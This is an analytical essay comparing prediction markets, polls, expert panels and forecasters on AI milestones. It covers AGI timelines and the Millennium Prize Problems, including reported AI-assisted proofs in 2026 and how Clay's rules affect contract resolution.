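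A reader who can't tell which forecast is better can average them. The average's Brier score equals the mean of the two scores minus a quarter of the squared difference between the forecasts. In Sethi and colleagues' 2021 study, the average of the model and the market scored 0.1499, better than either one, and it beat both on each of the last 26 days. The model had given high probabilities to the wrong outcomes in Florida and North Carolina, while the market's probabilities for Minnesota and New Hampshire had been too close to 50%. Averaging helps less when both forecasts are wrong in the same way, which is a particular risk with AI.

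### Comparisons that matched like with like

Many comparisons that favour markets over other forecasts are not fully fair. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) cites research that compared the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 polls over five presidential elections and found the markets closer to the result 74% of the time. But a June poll records how people would vote in June, and is not necessarily a forecast for November.

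The cleanest test assigned people to methods at random. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* compared a prediction market with "prediction polls", in which people enter probabilities and receive accuracy scores, over two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting tournament. More than 2,400 people forecast 261 events. The researchers explained in Scientific American that random assignment should have made the two groups equally skilled, so they could attribute differences in accuracy to the methods.

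Market prices beat the simple average of the polls. Team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the combined probabilities. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions. This may apply to AI milestones, since most of them are still at that early stage.

*Crowd Prediction Systems*, a 2024 follow-up by Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, used 136 questions and also varied the forecasters' skill. Its elite forecasters came from the top 2% of earlier seasons. The table halves the paper's scores to match the scale used here.

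| Method | Ordinary forecasters | Elite forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.108 | 0.087 |
| Team prediction polls | 0.102 | 0.078 |

Switching from ordinary to elite forecasters improved scores about three times as much as switching from markets to polls, even though the elite groups were less than a third as large. The difference between markets and polls was not statistically significant. Ordinary forecasters were randomly assigned to a method, but many elite forecasters chose theirs, so the elite comparison is weaker.

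In the same study, pairing the ordinary forecasters' market and poll scores by question gave their difference a standard error of 0.007 on this scale, compared with 0.019 if the scores were treated as unrelated samples. Reaching the same precision without pairing would take about seven times as many questions. Even with pairing, confirming a gap as small as the one between the ordinary groups would take roughly 1,450 questions.

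These results are limited evidence about AI contracts because the markets used play money and the median question across the tournament lasted 82 days. Atanasov and colleagues also compared an order book with an automated market maker in an earlier season, with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. The market maker was more accurate, especially on questions with few traders. Large exchanges mostly use order books, so their thinly traded AI contracts may be less accurate than the markets in the 136-question test.

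The closest comparison to forecasting AI research is forecasting whether published experiments will replicate. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined four projects in which researchers forecast whether 103 findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences would replicate. The forecasters first answered a survey, then traded in a market using tokens they could exchange for money.

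If a forecast of at least 50% counts as a prediction of success, the market's forecasts were correct for 75 findings and the survey's for 68, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average distance between forecast and outcome (the mean absolute error) was 0.384 for the market and 0.423 for the survey, and this paired difference was highly significant.

The second result is weaker than it looks, because absolute error rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes the chance is 60% expects an error of 0.48 if they report 60% and 0.40 if they report 100%. Market prices were more extreme than the survey averages. When Gordon and colleagues replaced each survey average with the share of people who expected success, which is also more extreme, the survey's error dropped to 0.39 and most of its gap with the market disappeared. Comparing Brier or logarithmic scores would be more convincing.

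Both methods were also too optimistic. The average market price implied that 63% of the findings would hold up and the survey implied 61%, but only 49% did. The two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.85, so their agreement did not rule out a shared error.

Crane and Strumpf's October 2026 study of election forecasters shows how much it matters to compare forecasters on the same questions. Kalshi's average Brier score was 0.041 across 56 state and district contests, while the British exchange Betfair scored 0.105 (lower is better) on the 25 it listed, which were mostly the close ones. On the same contests and days, Kalshi scored 0.101, almost the same as Betfair. Comparing an exchange's full record with an executive's few bold predictions raises the same problem.

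Bright Line Watch's July 2026 comparison uses unusually well-matched questions, though most have no scores yet. The organisers gave 568 political scientists six questions with Metaculus's exact resolution criteria and fine print. Because earlier surveys showed that these experts overestimate threats to democracy, the organisers adjusted the median answers using the experts' past forecasts and the actual outcomes. The adjusted median was a 14% chance that at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede in 2026, compared with 17% on Metaculus and 26% to 42% from the three AI systems.

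Metaculus and the AI systems also forecast a longer list of events for two periods. For 2027–2028, the correlation between the Metaculus forecasts and the median AI forecasts was 0.88. This is partly a result of easy cases, since the correlation falls to 0.65 without events that had already happened once in 2025–2026. For 2025–2026, the correlation was 0.30 on questions that were still open. Much of this disagreement came from differing views on whether past events already met the criteria. Metaculus gave a 3% chance that any state would lose an existing law against abusive lawsuits meant to silence critics, while Mantic gave 5%, FutureSearch 61% and Preseen 98%.

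## Two comparisons worked through: general AI and the Millennium Prize Problems

Forecasters differ by decades about when general AI will arrive, and no event has yet proved any of them right. For the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, readers can compare the forecasts with what happened, although most of the contracts are still open. AI helped produce proofs for two of the problems between September and November 2026.

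### General AI on a single date

Kalshi's contract on whether any company will announce AGI runs to the end of 2028, so the table uses 1 January 2029 as the common date. It gives each forecast as originally stated, then the chance it implies by that date. The Metaculus medians are from mid-2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel answered in April and May 2026.

| Forecast | What has to happen | As stated | Chance before 2029 |
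|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, April 2026 | Any company announces AGI | 62% before 2029 | 62% |
| Manifold, early 2025 | AI can do any intellectual task a person can | 47% before 2028, 57% before 2029 | 57% |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | One system passes four tests | Median 3 September 2027 | 65% |
| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes four harder tests | Median 8 November 2030 | 32% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Median 2050, if it happens by 2100 | About 4% |
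| Demis Hassabis, January 2026 | AGI | 50% within the decade | 6% to 34% |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Expected in late 2026 or early 2027 | Over 50% |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 | At least 35% to 65% |

The Metaculus figures in the last column assume that probability rises in a straight line between the lower quartile, median and upper quartile dates. Forecasters gave weakly general AI a 25% chance by 23 September 2026 and a 75% chance by 1 November 2029. For general AI, the corresponding dates were March 2028 and October 2036. The panel's 4% assumes a straight-line rise from zero in May 2026 to 20% at the end of 2039, which probably overstates the probability in the early years. Hassabis's range covers both readings of "within the decade" (2030 or 2036) and two shapes for the probability curve.

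Metaculus forecasters are predicting when an AI will pass specific tests. For the weaker question, a single system has to pass a Turing test, solve puzzles about ambiguous pronouns, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn the old Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The stronger question replaces these with a longer Turing test, a wide range of exam subjects, hard programming problems and the assembly of a complicated model car. An AI could do most office jobs and still not meet the stronger question's requirements because it couldn't assemble the car.

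The panel's definition excludes physical work but is otherwise stricter, because AI must outperform 90% of professionals in every desk occupation, within a cost limit, and a vote of panelists decides whether it has. Anthropic defines "powerful AI" as having the intellectual ability of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Kalshi's contract depends only on an announcement, which none of these definitions requires.

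### How much of the gap is wording

About 1,800 people forecast weakly general AI on Metaculus and about 1,900 forecast general AI, and many probably answered both questions. Neither question required forecasters to tie up money. The probabilities for 2029 still differ by 33 percentage points and the medians by 38 months, so the choice of tests alone can move a forecast by that much.

The site's medians don't fit together perfectly either. A smaller group of 357 forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after the weakly general one. Added to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for a system that can assemble the model car. These medians come from different groups of forecasters, so they needn't form a consistent sequence.

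The weaker forecast's lower quartile, September 2026, is also now in the past. A forecaster who thinks no system has yet passed the four tests, and who has learned nothing else since, should now cut the 65% to about 50% and move the median to December 2028. The fast progress of the autumn is a reason to move the median earlier again.

Kalshi's 62% is compatible with almost any view of the technology. If there is a 70% chance that a company would announce AGI once it was real, and a 20% chance that one would claim it prematurely if it wasn't, the price implies an 84% chance of real AGI. If those chances are 90% and 50%, the price implies 30%, and if they are 90% and 60%, it implies 7%. Many companies could make a premature claim, so a 60% chance of one isn't an extreme assumption, and the market price may not conflict with Hassabis's forecast.

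The forecasts of the panel and the AI Futures Project do conflict. An AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would also beat 90% of professionals at non-physical work. Once such an AI exists, the panel's event could be delayed only because the AI is too expensive, not on sale, or not yet acknowledged by most panelists. If these obstacles halve the chance, the AI Futures Project's forecast implies a probability of roughly 18% to 33% for the panel's event, compared with the panel's 4%.

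Some of the remaining gap arises because the AI Futures Project updated its forecasts in November, after six months of news that the panel hadn't seen. In the project's January 2026 forecasts, which are closer in time to the panel's, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. The panel's answers imply a 50% chance of AGI by about 2057. If panelists took five years to acknowledge AGI after it arrived, the gap between the panel and Lifland would shrink from 22 years to 17.

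Greenblatt's estimate of about 6% for powerful AI by early 2027 allows a cleaner comparison because he used Anthropic's own milestone and deadline. If Anthropic's "expect" means at least 50%, the two forecasts differ by at least about 44 points, and differences in milestone or deadline can't explain the gap.

So matching removes most of the apparent disagreement between the exchange and the experts. The remaining disagreement is among people who study AI for a living, and readers can't use a contract on announcements to determine which of them is right.

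A few AGI forecasts have already resolved. In early 2025, Polymarket priced the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI that year at 27%, and Kalshi priced it at 24%. OpenAI made no such announcement, so the Brier scores are 0.07 and 0.06. A Metaculus question on whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release also resolved "no". These were easy questions about what OpenAI would say publicly.

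Metaculus's median date for general AI has been unusually steady, moving from around the middle of 2030 in early 2025 to November 2030 in mid-2026. Over the same period, the lower quartile moved later by 15 months and the upper quartile moved earlier by more than two years, so forecasters seem to have become more confident in roughly the same date.

### What counts as solving a Millennium problem

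Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), the institute may award one of its $1 million prizes only after these conditions hold:

1. A qualifying outlet, normally a refereed journal of worldwide repute, has published the solution.
2. At least two years have passed since publication.
3. Mathematicians around the world generally accept the solution.
4. The solution answers the questions in the official description of the problem.

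Clay then decides whether the solution merits detailed study. If so, a committee of at least three people, two of them specialists, reports on it, and Clay can still decide to award nothing. Clay accepts no submissions, gives no reasons and keeps its deliberations private for 50 years. Traders therefore can't follow a decision as it develops, though they can with some drug approvals.

### What forecasters expected

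In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the Clay Mathematics Institute has to recognise the solution, and five specialist mathematicians have to agree that the AI-assisted part was original, important and probably beyond people working without AI. The median estimate for 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters.

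Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel's research, gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He noticed that the two-year wait practically ruled out 2027, because a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. The largest influence on his other numbers was a remark by Hassabis in early 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland thought his colleagues might have missed the remark or given more weight to Clay's rules.

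An estimate based only on the historical rate of solutions was much lower. A commenter on Manifold's *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved* counted about 500 years of combined waiting across the problems and one solution, the Poincaré conjecture, which is a rate of 1 in 500 per problem per year. At that rate, the six remaining problems would have about an 8% chance of producing at least one solution in seven years. The market's price for a Clay-recognised proof by anyone before 2030 was 47% in April 2025 and 41% in May.

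In July 2025, one Manifold user had two markets open whose titles differed only in capitalization. *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave 55% to the years 2025 to 2029, and *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave those years 31%. Both required a peer-reviewed paper and a proof that the AI had produced on its own.

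Adjusting for the markets' different rules widens this gap. The 31% market refunds everyone if nothing qualifies by 2051, so its price is a probability given that AI succeeds by then. The 55% market has outcomes running to the end of the century, and its prices implied a 90% chance of success by 2049, so its comparable figure is 55/90, or 61%. The 31% market's condition should also have been easier to meet, because it dates a success by the first preprint, while the 55% market uses the peer-reviewed paper.

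Thin trading is the more likely explanation. The 55% market had 46 traders and a volume of 2,400 in Manifold's play money, and the 31% market had 53 traders and a volume of 10,000. A third Manifold market, *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, had 173 traders and a volume of 66,000, and its price was also 31%.

Seventeen people forecast a similar event in Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). The AI must work independently and a journal must publish the proof or disproof, but the Clay Mathematics Institute has no role in resolving the question. The median forecast was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of the event happening before 2030.

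### Kalshi's ladder and the two-year wait

Kalshi's contracts are about the award itself and cover a solution by anyone, with or without AI. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* gives the June 2026 prices, and the research site Octagon AI gives earlier ones for three of the deadlines. The table also lists the latest journal publication date that would leave two years before each deadline. The final column gives the highest price at which a trader certain of "no" would not have bet in June, if the trader could earn 8% a year elsewhere and Kalshi paid 3.5%.

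| Award announced before | April 2026 | June 2026 | Publication needed by | Price a certain sceptic would ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | – | 3% | End of 2024 | 2 cents |
| 2028 | – | 13% | End of 2025 | 6 cents |
| 2029 | 17% | 33% | End of 2026 | 10 cents |
| 2030 | 33% | 38% | End of 2027 | 14 cents |
| 2035 | 57% | 58% | End of 2032 | 31 cents |

In June 2026 no generally accepted solution had been published, so an award before 2028 would have required Clay to change its rules. The cost of waiting explains most of the 3% price, but only about half of the 13% price.

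The 33% probability of an award before 2029 is stranger. A mathematician would have had to find a solution and publish it in a journal within six months, and Clay would have had to finish its review in the last months of 2028. Prices for the successive deadlines implied a 23% chance of an award during 2028, if none had come earlier, and about 7.5% a year from then until 2035. Nothing in Clay's rules would make 2028 stand out. Between April and June, the price for an award before 2029 had nearly doubled while the 2035 price had moved by a point, so a few orders may have pushed it up.

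Kalshi's traders could read the same two-year rule as Mayland, and anyone who did could have sold the 2028 contract at 13 cents.

### The proofs of September and November

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The prize problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth or can reach infinite speed. Clay's official description contains four statements, and proving any one of them would settle the problem. In two of them, smooth flows last forever, and in the other two, flows can break down, with an outside force allowed to act on the fluid.

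On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof of both breakdown statements. The proof shows that a fluid that starts at rest can develop a singularity in finite time under a smooth force, while its energy stays finite. About 10,000 autonomous agents found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, and a computer checked it in Lean, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

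Three days later Clay said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize. Credit was already in dispute. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had released AI-assisted results on related equations. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on their drafts, and OpenAI denied that it had.

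On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge published a proof that a fluid can break down with no outside force. The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard had put the chance that the proof was correct at 98 or 99%, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

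At the old rate of 1 solution per 500 problem-years, the chance of two or more solutions in a single year was about 1 in 14,000. OpenAI's system produced the construction for half of a third problem, Yang–Mills, which concerns the mathematics behind particle physics, but the other half remains open. As of 23 November, Clay listed Navier–Stokes and Riemann as "active" and had awarded no new prize, according to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*.

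### Which questions the proofs settle

Mathematicians have a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but Clay doesn't yet have a published solution it can consider. On 4 December, The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quoted Clay's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute hadn't decided what to do. Two days later, AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), an aggregator's summary of a report in The Decoder, said that Clay doesn't consider a computer check enough and that mathematicians also have to understand the proof and broadly accept it.

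That could take a while. Alpöge's work with Claude came to more than 250,000 pages, and he has admitted that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Clay has some room to move faster on publication because it can relax its conditions for a journal if specialists advise that a published solution is probably correct, and a computer check makes that advice easier to give. The two-year wait has no such exception, but Clay alone can modify its rules, so a rule change is the most plausible route to an early award.

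Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and Clay announced the award in 2010. At the same pace, awards for the 2026 proofs would come in about 2033. Kalshi's contract for an award before 2035 would then pay, but the one for 2030 would not. The panel's 2030 question would also settle as "no", though its 2040 question could settle as "yes".

A second obstacle is that Kalshi requires a "positive proof as originally stated" and doesn't count a counterexample or disproof unless the contract specifically includes one. OpenAI's result proves one of the statements in the official description, which sounds positive, but it also shows that smooth flows don't always last, which many people would call a disproof. Clay's rules treat a resolution of Navier–Stokes in either direction alike, so Clay could award the prize while Kalshi's staff ruled that the award didn't count.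 The Riemann proof avoids this problem because it establishes the hypothesis as Riemann stated it.

The Manifold and Metaculus questions can resolve without Clay, but they depend on how much of the work the AI did. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and steered the work towards a simpler version that he already understood. Manifold's three markets don't allow people to add mathematical insights, so the Riemann proof probably doesn't qualify. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof has a stronger case for qualifying, although Buckmaster's complaint, if true, would weaken it.

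The markets also differ in what help people may give the model. The market with 173 traders lets them "design, train, fine-tune or prompt" it. The two smaller markets leave prompting off their lists, although someone must have given 10,000 agents their instructions. All three markets accept "an officially accepted CMI submission" in place of a journal paper, but no proof can qualify that way because Clay takes no submissions.

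| Question | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Manifold, AI solves a problem before 2032 | Clay's recognition not needed, so the September proof has a strong claim to "yes" |
| Manifold, the three markets on AI working alone | Waiting for a journal, then a ruling on human help |
| Metaculus, AI working independently | The same |
| Expert panel, by 2027 | "No", unless Clay changes its rules |
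| Expert panel, by 2030 and 2040 | Open |
| Kalshi, award before 2027 or 2028 | "No", unless Clay changes its rules |
| Kalshi, award before 2029 | Needs publication by 31 December 2026 |
| Kalshi, award before 2030 or 2035 | Open |

The first row refers to Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?*, which traded at 35% in July 2025. It is the closest of these questions to the milestone most readers have in mind.

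Polymarket's 2025 contract had looser wording than Kalshi's. It would have paid if Clay announced a prize "or otherwise that any one of these problems has been solved" by the end of the year, according to Struct's *will a millennium prize problem be solved before the end of 2025*. A 2026 contract with the same wording would now depend on whether "apparently been settled" counts as an announcement that a problem has been solved.

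### How the ladder should respond

OpenAI's announcement on 8 September gave traders a reason to buy some of Kalshi's contracts but not others. The 2027 and 2028 deadlines were already impossible to meet. An award before 2029 would have required a journal to referee and publish the proof within 16 weeks, and by the time of the Riemann proof, six weeks remained.

The 2030 contract is harder to price. Suppose a reader gives a 60% chance that a journal publishes one of the proofs by the end of 2027, and a 25% chance that Clay then completes its review and makes the award before 2030. The contract is then worth 0.60 × 0.25 = $0.15, less than half its June price. The chance of a rule change would raise that value. For the 2035 contract, a 90% chance of publication in time and an 85% chance of an award after that give a value of about 77 cents, well above the June price of 58 cents.

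AI has therefore reached the milestone, but one contract people might have used to bet on it could still be worth less than before. Someone who watched only the 2030 price might conclude that the proofs were in doubt.

### What can be scored

The settled questions were all about 2025, and all resolved "no". Polymarket's contract drew 228 traders and about $50,000 before it closed, and Orrery's *Resolution Risk* lists it as "no". Manifold's *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, which had a deadline of June 2025, also resolved "no". In October 2025, the prices in Manifold's *Which Millennium Prize problem will be solved in the year 2025* were 2% each for Riemann and Navier–Stokes and 1% for each of three other problems. Those prices have Brier scores of 0.0004 or lower, but answering 1% to every question would have scored just as well.

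For the open questions, the ranking of the forecasts depends on how each question is resolved. The table scores each forecast for roughly the end of the decade, first as if the question resolves "yes" and then as if it resolves "no".

| Forecast | Chance | Brier score if "yes" | Brier score if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, by 2030 | 20.4% | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Metaculus, before 2030 | 26.5% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
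| Manifold, 53 traders, 2025 to 2029 | 31% | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Manifold, 173 traders, before 2030 | 31% | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Kalshi, award before 2030 | 38% | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Mayland, by 2030 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Manifold, 46 traders, 2025 to 2029 | 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The "yes" column also shows how well each number did if read as a forecast of the milestone, and the expert panel did worst. But the panel was forecasting Clay's recognition as well as AI's ability, and if Clay hasn't acted by the end of 2030, the panel will have the best score in the table. Panelists may have expected a proof but doubted that Clay would recognise it in time. If they gave Clay a 50% chance of doing so, their 20% implied a 40% chance of a timely proof, which is still too low but much better.

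Hassabis's remark came closest on timing. A year and a half from early 2025 is the middle of 2026, and the first proof appeared in September. Later press coverage had suggested that his company was working on Navier–Stokes, but OpenAI solved that problem, so the remark was wrong about Google DeepMind. He had also said only that a solution "might" be that close, and people now remember the remark partly because it came nearly true. A 50% forecast for the end of June 2026 based on the remark would have scored 0.25, no better than a coin toss.

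One success does little to separate good forecasters from lucky ones. Suppose a reader initially thought the 55% and 31% markets on Manifold equally likely to be the better guide. A "yes" favours the 55% market by 55 to 31, which raises its chance of being the better guide from 50% to 64%. Three independent successes at the same odds would have raised it to about 85%.

The three proofs weren't independent. Alpöge worked on two of them, the companies used models of the same generation, and OpenAI's proof dealt with a problem on which Buckmaster and Alpöge were already making progress. The proofs are therefore closer to one event than to three. They favour the 55% market, which also had the fewest traders.
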